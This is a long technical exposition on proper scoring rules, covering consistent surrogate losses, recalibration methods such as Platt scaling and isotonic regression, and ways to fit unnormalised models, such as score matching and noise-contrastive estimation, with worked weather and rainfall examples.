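Even a builder who cares only about decisions has trouble minimizing the zero-one loss directly, because small changes to the model's parameters usually leave every decision the same, so an algorithm has no slope to follow. Frongillo and Waggoner also note that the problem is generally NP-hard, which means no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. Builders therefore minimize a surrogate loss, usually a convex one, and turn the resulting raw score into a decision with a fixed rule. For hinge loss, the rule is to predict rain if the score is positive.

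Hinge loss elicits a score of +1 or −1, and the sign of that score is the more likely outcome, which is the property that zero-one loss elicits. This is called indirect elicitation because a decision rule converts the elicited score into the more likely outcome.

Consistency further requires that, as the data grow, a model whose surrogate loss approaches the minimum also makes decisions whose zero-one loss approaches the minimum. Suppose the rule predicted rain only if the score was at least 1. The best score would still lead to the right decision. But if rain has probability 0.9, a score of 0.999 has an expected hinge loss of 0.2008, almost the minimum of 0.2, and the rule would predict no rain and be wrong 90% of the time. A cut-off at zero avoids the problem, because every score on the wrong side of it has an expected loss well above the minimum.

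Like hinge loss, logistic loss is a consistent surrogate for zero-one loss, but it also recovers the probability. A builder who might need probabilities later therefore has a good reason to choose logistic loss.

### Abstaining, and why one output may not be enough

A forecaster may prefer to abstain when she is unsure. Suppose her loss is 0 for naming the right outcome, 1 for the wrong one and 1/2 for abstaining. Naming an outcome with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so she should abstain unless some outcome has a probability above one half. She names rain if her belief is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and abstains if it is (0.45, 0.30, 0.25).

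No convex surrogate with a single raw score can recover this decision for three outcomes. Suppose the best score is a when rain is certain, b when cloud is certain and c when sun is certain, with a < b < c. At b, the loss for a rainy day is no longer falling as the score rises, and the loss for a sunny day is not yet rising. Some mixture of rain and sun balances the two slopes, which makes b a best score for that mixture. The model then predicts cloud on a day when cloud is impossible. Reordering the outcomes doesn't help, because one of them is always in the middle.

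More outputs leave room to go around the middle outcome. According to Frongillo and Waggoner, the obvious approach to abstention needs n − 1 outputs for n outcomes, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found a surrogate that needs only about log n. To see how it works, add snow as a fourth outcome and give each outcome a code made of two signs:

| Decision | Point | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
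| Rain | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Cloud | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Sun | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Snow | (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Abstain | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The model outputs two raw scores, x₁ and x₂. If the outcome that occurs has the code (c₁, c₂), the loss is the larger of 0 and 1 − min(c₁x₁, c₂x₂). This loss is convex, and at the five points in the table it is exactly twice the abstention loss. With 1,000 outcomes, ten signs are enough to give each outcome its own code, so the model needs 10 outputs instead of 999. However, the smaller set of outputs gives less information about the probabilities. Scores of (1, 1) show that rain has a probability of at least one half, and scores of (0, 0) show only that no outcome's probability is above one half.

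### The embedding framework

Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2019), in *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, turned this kind of construction into a general method. The method assigns each possible decision a point in a space of raw scores, keeps the original losses at those points, and extends them between the points with a convex function. They prove that this is equivalent, in a strong sense, to using polyhedral losses, which are convex and made of flat pieces. For any polyhedral loss, they also construct a decision rule that makes it consistent for the decision problem it embeds.

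A later version, *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022), explains how to work backwards from a surrogate to its decision problem. The analyst divides the space of scores into regions where the loss is linear for every outcome and looks at their corners. For hinge loss, the corners are −1 and 1. At 1, the loss is 0 if it rains and 2 if it does not, and at −1 the losses are reversed. Hinge loss therefore embeds twice the zero-one loss. The cut-off for predicting rain can then be any number strictly between −1 and 1.

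Working backwards can also show that a loss solves a different problem from the one its users intended. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer extended hinge loss to several outcomes. Their loss is 1 minus the lead of the correct outcome's score over the highest other score, or zero if the lead is more than 1. Equal scores give a loss of 1 whichever outcome occurs, and no other scores have a lower expected loss unless some outcome has a probability above one half. Equal scores are therefore best for both the beliefs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.35, 0.40), although rain is most likely under the first and sun under the second, so no decision rule can pick the most likely outcome from the scores in both cases. The loss is inconsistent for finding the most likely outcome, but it embeds twice the abstention loss.

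### Why real scores still carry some information

In practice, a support vector machine produces scores other than +1 and −1. The earlier result assumes that the score for each case can be set freely, but a simple support vector machine computes every score as a linear function of the case's measurements.

Suppose a humidity reading takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the chance of rain rises with it. The model's score is t times the reading, and t = 1 minimizes the expected hinge loss.

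| Reading | Chance of rain | Best free score | Best linear score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | −1 | −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 30% | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 90% | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The linear scores put the four readings in the right order, and each score corresponds to a single chance of rain, but this is due to the model's linear form, not hinge loss. If we swap the chances of rain at 1 and 2, and also those at −1 and −2, the best linear scores stay the same, although a score of 2 now corresponds to a 70% chance of rain and a score of 1 to 90%. The builder can discover this only by checking how often it rained on days with each score.

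### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

To recover probabilities, the builder keeps the model fixed, collects cases that were not used in training, and fits a map from raw scores to probabilities by minimizing a proper loss on the outcomes. The cases need to be new because training has already pushed the scores of the training cases towards the correct side of the boundary, so those scores look more reliable than scores on future cases will be.

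John Platt proposed a map for support vector machines in 1999. It applies the logistic function to a rescaled and shifted score,

q = 1/(1 + e^(−(αx + β))),

and chooses α and β to minimize the logarithmic loss on the held-out cases. This is logistic loss with a score that is linear in α and β, so a downhill search can't get stuck in the wrong place. In the humidity example, the best values are α = 1.01 and β = 0, which give the probabilities in the table's last column. They are slightly off because the formula makes the log-odds at a score of 2 twice those at a score of 1, while the true log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85.

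The formula is exact if the scores on rainy days and dry days follow normal distributions with the same variance. For example, if the average score is 1 on rainy days and −1 on dry days, the variance is 2, and rain falls on half of all days, then the log-odds of rain equal the score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, that unequal variances add a term in x². Quadratic scaling includes that term, so it has three parameters instead of two.

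Platt scaling can also recalibrate a model that already outputs probabilities, but the builder should first convert them to log-odds. If she puts the probabilities straight into the formula, as scikit-learn does, no choice of α and β leaves them all unchanged, so she will distort a model that was already correct. On the image classifiers in CalArena, Platt scaling reduced the average Brier loss by 0.011 when applied to probabilities and by 0.034 when applied to log-odds.

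Temperature scaling, the simplest method for several outcomes, keeps the softmax link and fits only its temperature, again by minimizing the logarithmic loss. Suppose a weather model gave scores of 2 for rain, 1 for cloud and 0 for sun on many held-out days, of which 50% were rainy, 30% cloudy and 20% sunny. The outcomes that occurred had an average score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. The best temperature, about 2.15, gives the softmax distribution the same average score, with probabilities of (0.495, 0.310, 0.195). Without recalibration, softmax would have given rain a probability of 0.665. The predicted outcome stays the same because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the scores.

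### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Suppose four held-out cases, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1. The method starts by using each case's outcome as its probability. The second probability is then higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. With more data, it keeps merging neighbouring groups until no group has a higher average than the next, which is why it is usually called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

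A direct formula gives the same answer. The probability for case t is

the maximum over i ≤ t of the minimum over j ≥ t of r(i, j),

where r(i, j) is the share of ones among cases i to j. For the second case, starting at i = 1 gives shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, with a minimum of 1/3. Starting at i = 2 gives 1, 1/2 and 2/3, with a minimum of 1/2. The larger minimum is 1/2.

Brümmer and du Preez (2013) proved in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* that no other ordered set of probabilities has a lower total loss on these cases under any regular binary proper rule. Their argument starts with a group of cases that all receive the same report q. If the event happens in a share r of them, the slope of the average loss is (q − r)·w(q), where w, the second derivative of G, is never negative. The loss therefore never falls as q moves away from r, whichever rule we use.

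The first and last cases above already have a loss of zero. The second and third have outcomes 1 and 0, so raising the second report or lowering the third would reduce that case's loss, but the order requirement prevents the second report from exceeding the third. The two reports must therefore share one value, and the best shared value under a proper rule is the frequency of 1s in the pair, 0.5. The same reasoning justifies every later merger in a longer list.

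Earlier proofs covered only losses that are convex in the reported probability. Brümmer and du Preez needed only the weaker fact that the loss never falls as q moves away from r, so their result also covers rules that penalize errors at a single decision threshold. These rules are not strictly proper, so other sets of probabilities may score equally well.

*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) notes that a map fitted to development data loses this optimality on the data used for evaluation. The four-case fit, for example, gives a probability of 1 to every new case with a higher score than the last of the four, so the logarithmic loss is infinite if the event does not happen.

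Venn–Abers prediction reduces this risk by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if its outcome were 0 and once as if it were 1. For a new case that scores above the other four, the fits give a lower probability p₀ of 0.5 and an upper probability p₁ of 1. The method combines them into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which here is 0.67.

### Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart

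Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, is of little use on its own. A forecaster who reports 50% every day in the humidity example is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a humid day from a dry one. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers and found that a model that always predicted the overall frequency had the best average rank on one measure of calibration.

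Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart. A common measure of it is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happens has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it does not. A strictly increasing map keeps every pair of cases in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can merge scores, which turns some pairs into ties, but it never corrects a wrongly ordered pair.

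Proper losses measure both qualities at once. If r(q) is the frequency of the event among cases with the report q, then

average Brier loss = average of (q − r(q))² + average of r(q)(1 − r(q)).

The first average is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error, which is small when the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Recalibration can reduce the calibration error to zero, but Berta and colleagues point out that it cannot reduce the refinement error. A recalibration map can only preserve the groups of cases that share a report or merge them, which loses distinctions between reports.

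The humidity example shows how much information hinge loss can discard. After perfect recalibration, the linear scores have a Brier loss of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. The free scores of −1 and +1 become probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, with a loss of 0.16. No map from the free scores can reduce this to 0.15, because each score covers two kinds of day. For example, 70% days and 90% days both get a score of +1.

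### How the methods compare

Berta and colleagues assembled nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one model's predictions on one data set. They fitted every recalibration method on validation cases and measured how much it reduced the Brier and logarithmic losses on separate test cases. Recalibration can lower these losses only by reducing the calibration error, and any loss of discrimination adds to them.

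The table shows average reductions in loss, multiplied by 100, for yes-or-no outcomes. A negative number means the method made predictions worse. The older tabular models include random forests and boosted trees, and the newer ones include large pretrained networks.

| Method | Older tabular: Brier | Older tabular: log | Newer tabular: Brier | Newer tabular: log | Images: Brier | Images: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
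| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 1.43 | 3.21 | 97.1 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 3.39 | 102.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.23 | 2.81 | 102.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | −16.2 | 0.15 | −2.9 | 3.02 | −23.4 |

Recalibration clearly helped the image classifiers, though only in 13 experiments. The gains on tabular data were small, and their 95% intervals include zero. Isotonic regression reduced the Brier loss in all three groups but increased the logarithmic loss in all three, as expected from a method that assigns probabilities of 0 and 1. The intervals for these increases are also wide, so the fact that the loss rose in every group is better evidence than any single figure.

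With many outcomes, more flexible methods helped only when their flexibility was constrained. Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a weight for every pair of outcomes and an offset for each outcome. It barely improved on temperature scaling, but a version with penalties suited to the number of cases and outcomes ranked first on average across three groups of experiments. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of images, matrix scaling needs about a million parameters, which made it too slow to fit. A mixture of temperature scaling, the original probabilities and a uniform forecast did best there.

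Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 classifiers, including support vector machines, on tabular yes-or-no tasks. On average, Venn–Abers prediction lowered the logarithmic loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling but weights ln p and ln(1 − p) separately. Platt scaling lowered the loss in only 49.8% of cases, so its average gain came from large improvements in some cases.

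Some of the strongest models, including CatBoost and TabICL, seldom gained from any of the recalibration methods and often got worse. Part of the damage may come from setting aside cases for recalibration, which left fewer for training. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of recalibration itself.

### When the data shift

A map from scores to probabilities, fitted on held-out cases, is reliable only if a given score keeps corresponding to the same probability on new cases. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested this with image classifiers. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling reduced the error of the ConvNeXt model from 0.094 to 0.016. They then applied 19 kinds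 of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. For the EVA model, temperature scaling increased the error by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth.

The newer models in this study were underconfident on ordinary pictures, and recalibration removed this underconfidence by making them more confident. Corrupting the pictures lowered the models' accuracy more than their confidence. Without recalibration, their original underconfidence partly offset this effect.

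A shift can worsen both calibration and discrimination even when the pictures look normal. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained models to recognize broad categories, such as dogs, and tested them on kinds of dog that were absent from the training data. In their largest test, the accuracy of one standard network fell from 91% on familiar kinds to 61% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Recalibration on the familiar kinds reduced the miscalibration but did not eliminate it. The AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones also fell on every data set, by up to 0.18, and no rescaling of confidence can reverse that drop.

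Calibration can be repaired after some shifts, such as a change in the base rate alone. Suppose rain falls on 10% of days instead of 50%, but rainy days and dry days each produce the same distribution of scores as before. A calibrated probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of 4 × (0.1/0.9), or 0.44 to 1, which is a probability of 31%. Brümmer and du Preez show that isotonic regression can separate out the score's contribution to the log-odds, and that the result is optimal whatever the base rate. A builder can then add the log-odds of the current base rate.

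If the mix of conditions changes instead, the builder can reweight the held-out cases. For example, if humid days make up 20% of those cases but 80% of future ones, each humid day should get a weight of 4 and each dry day a weight of 1/4. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two requirements for this method. The chance of each outcome under given conditions must stay the same, and the held-out data must include every condition that will occur in future. The unfamiliar dogs violate the second requirement, because there are no held-out cases of them to reweight.

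## Scoring unnormalised densities without the normalising constant

Softmax turns the weather model's scores of (2, 1, 0) into the weights (7.39, 2.72, 1) and divides each by their sum, 11.11. But a picture with 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and no computer can add up that many weights. If the outcome is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which often has no formula. The builder of an unnormalised model can compute the weight of any single outcome, but not the normalising constant needed to turn the weights into probabilities.

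She can't fit such a model by putting the weights straight into the logarithmic rule. As with the raw scores in the first section, multiplying all the weights by 10 lowers the loss by ln 10, or 2.30, so a fitting algorithm would keep increasing them. The Brier rule is no easier to use. Kanamori and Takenouchi (2016) point out in *Graph-based Composite Local Bregman Divergences on Discrete Sample Spaces* that it needs both the normalising constant and the sum of the squared weights.

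### Rules that ignore the scale

A scoring rule is homogeneous if multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged. Any proper rule becomes homogeneous if the weights are first divided by their sum, but this requires the normalising constant. Other homogeneous rules come from convex functions G of the weights w that satisfy G(λw) = λG(w) for every positive λ.

To see why, start from the general formula for a proper loss. When outcome i occurs, the loss is

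−G(w) − Gᵢ(w) + [w₁G₁(w) + w₂G₂(w) + …],

where Gᵢ is the slope of G as wᵢ changes. If G scales with its argument, differentiating G(λw) = λG(w) with respect to λ at λ = 1 shows that the bracket equals G(w). It cancels the first term and leaves a loss of −Gᵢ(w). This loss is homogeneous, because doubling all the weights doubles both the height of G and the distances between points, and so leaves the slopes alone. The converse also holds, as Kanamori and Takenouchi recount: every proper homogeneous rule comes from a convex function of this kind.

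The spherical rule takes G to be the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²). For weights (7.39, 2.72, 1), the length is 7.94 and its slopes with respect to the three weights are (0.931, 0.343, 0.126). These slopes are the rewards if the outcome is rain, cloud or sun, respectively, and the losses are their negatives. Multiplying the weights by 10, to (73.9, 27.2, 10), leaves the rewards unchanged.

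*Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains the rule geometrically. The expected reward is the length of the belief vector times the cosine of the angle between the belief and the weights, so it is largest when the two point in the same direction. A forecaster with belief (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) expects a reward of 0.714 from the weights above, 0.704 from (2, 1, 0) and 0.577 from equal weights. Two sets of weights that point in the same direction always get the same score, but they also describe the same distribution.

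The pseudo-spherical family generalises this with a positive number γ. The reward is (wᵢ/N)^γ, where N = (Σⱼ wⱼ^(1 + γ))^(1/(1 + γ)). Setting γ = 1 gives the spherical rule. But N still sums over every outcome, so for the 100-pixel picture it is as hard to compute as the normalising constant.

### Estimating the sum from samples

Yu and colleagues avoided computing the sum by sampling. They trained energy-based models, neural networks that give each picture x an energy E(x) and therefore a weight e^(−E(x)). A program can draw pictures from such a model without knowing the normalising constant, by starting somewhere and taking many small steps towards lower energy with random noise added. Training then lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of generated ones. With the logarithmic rule, this is an older method called contrastive divergence, and the pseudo-spherical version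 approaches it as γ approaches zero.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, contrastive divergence scored a Fréchet inception distance of 37.9 and the spherical rule scored 29.8. This distance compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. Setting γ = −0.5 gave the best result, 28.0, but the rule may not be strictly proper when γ is negative, so propriety can't explain the whole improvement. On pictures of faces, the same setting scored 20.4, against 26.1 for contrastive divergence. A rival method with a specially designed network reached 10.2.

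They also fitted a single normal distribution to data contaminated with points from another distribution. With 20% contamination, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean distribution was 0.39 for contrastive divergence and 0.000006 for the spherical rule. With 30%, these rose to 0.54 and 0.31, but the pseudo-spherical rule with γ = 2 gave 0.0003. The model assigns an outlier a low weight, and the logarithmic loss grows without limit as that weight approaches zero, whereas a pseudo-spherical reward never falls below zero.

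This robustness also depends on the model. A single normal distribution can't fit both groups of data, but a flexible model trained with a strictly proper rule would learn the contaminated distribution. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they used partly trained networks as the starting point for their contamination tests on images. These 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from simple networks and small images.

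### Score matching

A rule that avoids the sum altogether can use only a few of the weights. If it uses only the weight of the outcome that occurs, it must essentially be the logarithmic rule, which is not homogeneous. But the ratio of two weights doesn't depend on the normalising constant. For a continuous outcome x, comparing the weights of neighbouring values gives the slope of ln w,

s(x) = w′(x)/w(x).

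Multiplying an unnormalised density w by 10 raises ln w by 2.30 everywhere, so the slope of ln w stays the same. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen proposed fitting a model by matching the slope of its log density to that of the true log density. He called the method score matching because statisticians also use "score" for the slope of a log density.

Let p be the true density and r(x) = p′(x)/p(x) its slope. The aim is to minimize the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of

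½(r − s)² = ½r² − rs + ½s².

The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the builder can estimate the average of the last from data. The middle term contains the unknown r. But p·r = p′, so the average of rs is the integral of p′s, and integration by parts gives

∫ p′s dx = (p·s at the upper end) − (p·s at the lower end) − ∫ p·s′ dx.

If p·s approaches zero at both ends, the average of −rs is therefore the average of s′. Apart from a constant, the builder is minimizing the average of

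s′(x) + ½s(x)²,

which she can compute from the weights alone. The rule is strictly proper as long as the boundary terms vanish, because two densities with the same slope everywhere differ only by a constant factor, and both have to integrate to one.

For an outcome with several coordinates, the loss sums this expression over them. A picture with thousands of pixels therefore needs thousands of second derivatives. These take a lot of computation for a neural network, so Yu and colleagues list several methods that approximate the sum of the derivatives.

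### Recovering a normal distribution

Suppose a river model gives the water level x the weight e^(−(x − m)²/(2v)), which is a normal density without its constant. Its slope is s = −(x − m)/v and s′ = −1/v, so the loss is

−1/v + (x − m)²/(2v²).

If the data have mean M and variance V, the average loss is −1/v + [V + (M − m)²]/(2v²). It is smallest when m = M. The slope with respect to 1/v is then −1 + V/v, which is zero at v = V, so the rule recovers both the mean and the variance. For levels of 2, 3, 3 and 4 metres, the best values are m = 3 and v = 0.5, with an average loss of −1. Doubling v raises the loss to −0.75, and halving v raises it to 0. The logarithmic rule applied to the same weights has a loss of (x − m)²/(2v), which a builder could reduce towards zero by increasing v.

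Score matching accepts weights with an infinite total. A constant weight over the whole number line has a loss of 0, which is worse than the fitted normal density's negative loss. Dawid and Musio (2014) use this feature in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* to compare Bayesian models whose prior distributions have infinite totals.

*Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) gives an example in which missing data make the normalising constant awkward. Readings follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, but an instrument records a reading x only with probability k(x). Score matching estimates the mean by averaging x − k′(x)/k(x) over the recorded readings. If k is the logistic function, the instrument misses low readings more often, and the adjustment compensates by lowering each recorded value. A reading of 0, which the instrument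 records half the time, counts as −0.5, and a reading of 2, which it records 88% of the time, counts as 1.88.

### When the boundary terms do not vanish

Parry and colleagues note that the boundary terms can be dropped if every density falls to zero at both ends and the slope of its logarithm has a finite limit there. These conditions exclude normal densities, whose log slopes grow without limit, although the boundary terms still vanish for them because the density shrinks much faster than the slope grows. Werner Ehm and Tilmann Gneiting found alternative conditions that include the normal case.

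Score matching can fail when the boundary terms don't vanish, as in a model of daily rainfall that gives x millimetres the weight e^(−λx), with x at least zero. The log of the weight has slope −λ everywhere, so the score-matching loss is ½λ², which is smallest at λ = 0 whatever the data are. The derivation fails because it relies on the density being zero at x = 0, where an exponential density is highest.

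Parry and colleagues instead apply score matching to ln x, which can be any real number. For the rainfall model, this gives a loss of ½λ²x² − 2λx plus a constant, and the best λ is twice the average of x divided by the average of x². If rainfall is exponential with a mean of 5 millimetres, the average of x² is 50, so λ is 0.2, the correct value.

### Which local rules exist

Parry and colleagues call a rule local of order m if it depends on the density only through its value and first m derivatives at the outcome. The logarithmic rule has order 0 and score matching has order 2. Parry and colleagues show that such rules exist for every even order and for no odd order. Each is a combination of the logarithmic rule and a homogeneous rule, so a rule with no logarithmic part can be computed without the normalising constant.

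The homogeneous rules come from a function φ that scales with its arguments, as G did. In the simplest case, φ depends on the density q₀ and its derivative q₁ at the outcome, and the loss is

(slope of φ in q₀) − d/dx (slope of φ in q₁).

Score matching uses φ = −q₁²/(2q₀). Its derivatives with respect to q₀ and q₁ are ½s² and −s, so the loss is ½s² + s′, as before. If φ uses derivatives up to the t-th, the formula differentiates up to t more times, giving a rule of order 2t. Sometimes the highest derivative cancels, but Parry and colleagues prove that a simpler φ then produces the same rule, so the order is still even.

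Here an honest forecaster's expected loss is the integral of φ, apart from boundary terms, so φ has to be concave, whereas G was convex. The extra expected loss from a misreport is the integral of the gap between φ and its tangents, which is never negative if φ is concave. Without concavity, the formula guarantees only that the expected loss is stationary at the honest report.

For example, φ = −q₁³/q₀² is not concave, and it gives a loss of 2s³ + 6s·s′. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution is normal with mean 3 and variance 1, and reports a normal distribution with mean m and the same variance. Her expected loss is −2(3 − m)³. The expected loss is flat at m = 3, but she can reduce it from 0 to −2 by reporting a mean of 2, and further by reporting an even lower mean. Changing φ to −q₁⁴/q₀³ makes it concave, and the resulting loss, 3s⁴ + 12s²·s′, is proper when the boundary terms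 vanish.

### Discrete outcomes

When outcomes are discrete, a rule can compare the outcome that occurs with a few neighbours instead of using derivatives. For a black-and-white picture, the neighbours might be the pictures that differ from it in one pixel. The ratio of the two pictures' weights determines the chance that this pixel is black, given all the others.

Julian Besag's pseudolikelihood (1975) applies the logarithmic rule to the conditional probability of each variable given the others and adds up the losses. Hyvärinen's ratio matching (2007) does the same with the Brier rule. For a picture of 100 black-and-white pixels, either method needs 101 unnormalised weights instead of the 2¹⁰⁰ needed to compute the normalising constant.

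Suppose a weekend forecast gives a weight of 4 to rain on both days, 2 to two dry days, and 1 to each mixed outcome. If it rains on both days, changing Saturday to dry would lower the weight from 4 to 1, so the conditional probability of rain on Saturday, given rain on Sunday, is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The same is true of Sunday, given rain on Saturday. The pseudolikelihood loss is −2 ln 0.8, or 0.45. The ratio matching loss is half the sum of the squared errors, ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04.

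| Weekend | Pseudolikelihood loss | Ratio-matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both days wet | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Both days dry | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| One wet, one dry | 2.71 | 0.54 |

Dawid and Musio argue that pseudolikelihood, which statisticians have usually treated as an approximation to the full likelihood, can be used as a proper scoring rule in its own right. It adds up a score for each variable given the others, and each of these scores is proper, so the total is too. It is strictly proper if the conditional probabilities determine the whole distribution. This holds if every outcome has a positive probability, because the conditional probabilities then give the ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes that differ in one variable. The ratio for any other pair comes from changing one variable at a time and multiplying the ratios for each step. Kanamori and Takenouchi represent the outcomes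 as points in a graph, with lines between neighbours, and show that whether a local rule recovers the distribution depends on the graph's structure.

The chain of ratios breaks if the outcomes in between never happen. If Saturday and Sunday are always both wet or both dry, each day's weather is certain given the other's. A forecast that gives wet weekends a 90% chance then has the same pseudolikelihood loss as one that gives them 10%.

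### Learning the constant from noise

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed in 2010, estimates the normalising constant instead of avoiding it. The builder mixes real cases with artificial ones drawn from a noise distribution n, whose probabilities she knows, and fits the model to tell them apart. If the two kinds are equally numerous, the odds that case x is real are

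c·w(x)/n(x),

where c is an extra parameter that should end up as 1 divided by the normalising constant. She fits c and the weights together by applying the logarithmic rule to the labels "real" and "noise".

Suppose the real frequencies of rain, cloud and sun are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and the noise gives each a probability of one third. A rainy case is twice as likely to be real as noise. With a weight of 7.39 for rain, the model predicts these odds only if c = 0.09, which is 1/11.11. The frequencies of cloud and sun give the same value. If the builder multiplies all the weights by 10, c falls to 0.009 and the loss stays the same. She can't gain by inflating c, because the model would then give noise too high a probability of being real.

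In noise-contrastive estimation, the choice of noise affects how much the model learns. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the model can distinguish the two without learning much about the relative weights of realistic outcomes. Yu and colleagues report that the method usually needs carefully designed noise to work well, such as noise from a second model trained at the same time.

### A common construction

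*A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators* (Nagai and Yano, 2026) sets out the structure that the methods described so far share. Each method applies a linear operation, such as differentiation, to the density and divides the result by the density to get a ratio y. A concave function h then turns the ratio into a loss.

| Method | What the operation produces, before division by the density | h(y) |
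|---|---|---|
| Score matching | The derivative of the density | −½y² |
| Ratio matching | The density after flipping one variable | y/(4 + 4y), summed over variables |
| Pseudolikelihood | The total over all values of one variable | ln y, summed over variables |
| Noise-contrastive estimation (equal numbers) | The noise density times the total over all outcomes | (1 + y) ln(1 + y) − y ln y |
| Logarithmic rule | The total over all outcomes | ln y |

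In the first three rows, the normalising constant appears in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, so it cancels. In the last two, the operation sums over all outcomes, so the constant remains.

Let y be the model's ratio and y* the true one. A tangent to a concave function never falls below it, so

h(y) + h′(y)·(y* − y) ≥ h(y*),

with equality when y = y*. If the expected loss is the average of the left-hand side, the honest report is therefore best. The left-hand side contains the unknown y*, but the average of h′(y)·y* over the true density is the integral of h′(y) times the operation applied to that density. Moving the operation onto h′(y) gives an average that the builder can estimate from data. For score matching, this step is the integration by parts above. Nagai and Yano prove that the resulting rule is proper for any concave h. It is strictly proper if h is strictly concave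 and no two distributions in the model have the same ratios.

### How much data the rules need

Some strictly proper rules need more data than others to get equally close to the true distribution. The usual benchmark is maximum likelihood, which means fitting with the logarithmic rule. A method is asymptotically efficient if its estimates have the same variance as maximum likelihood estimates in large samples.

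Nagai and Yano show that, under regularity conditions, a method that avoids the normalising constant is efficient exactly when the slopes of its loss with respect to the parameters are independent linear combinations of the slopes of the log density, one for each parameter. They also show that each slope of the loss equals a certain operator applied to the corresponding slope of the log density. For score matching, the operator turns a function f into f″ + f′·s, where s is the derivative of the log density with respect to the data. Under suitable boundary conditions, the result averages to zero under the model. Operators with this property are called Stein operators, after the statistician Charles Stein.

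Score matching passes this test for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, where it gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood. For exponential rainfall, the version based on ln x fails because the slope of its loss with respect to λ, λx² − 2x, is not a multiple of the slope of the log density, 1/λ − x. This version's estimates have twice the variance of maximum likelihood estimates, so it needs twice as much data for the same precision.

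Another version from Nagai and Yano's paper weights the squared slope by x and gives a loss of ½λ²x − λ. The slope of this loss in λ is λx − 1, which is −λ times the slope of the log density in λ, so this version is efficient. The best λ is 1 divided by the average rainfall, as in maximum likelihood. Both versions are proper and ignore the normalising constant, but a builder who chooses this one could need only half as much data.

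Pseudolikelihood is efficient for Boltzmann machines with up to three variables. The log weight of a Boltzmann machine is a sum of terms for single variables and pairs. Noise-contrastive estimation meets the condition when the noise has the same distribution as the data, although this part of the analysis does not treat c as a separate unknown. The result is hard to use directly, because anyone who could sample from the data distribution and compute its probabilities would not need to fit a model.

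The loss of efficiency can be large. In *The Hyvärinen scoring rule in Gaussian linear time series models*, Columbu, Mameli and colleagues (2019) simulated 200 series of 50 values each and repeated this 1,000 times. When each value was a fraction of the previous one plus random noise, score matching lost much of its efficiency as that fraction approached 1, whereas applying the logarithmic rule to neighbouring pairs of values lost little. In moving-average series, where each value depends on the current and previous random shocks, score matching did better than the pairwise method. Every series followed a normal distribution, so score matching's efficiency for an unrestricted normal distribution doesn't carry over to one whose variances and correlations all depend on a single parameter.

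### Well-separated clusters

Score matching has particular trouble with data in separate clusters. Suppose the water below a dam averages 10 metres deep when the gate is shut and 20 metres when it is open, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each case, and the gate is open half the time. A model gets both clusters right but assigns a probability of 90% to the gate being open. This mistake adds 0.51 to the expected loss under the logarithmic rule, but only about 0.000008 under score matching. Misplacing both clusters by 10 centimetres would add 0.005 under score matching, over 600 times as much.

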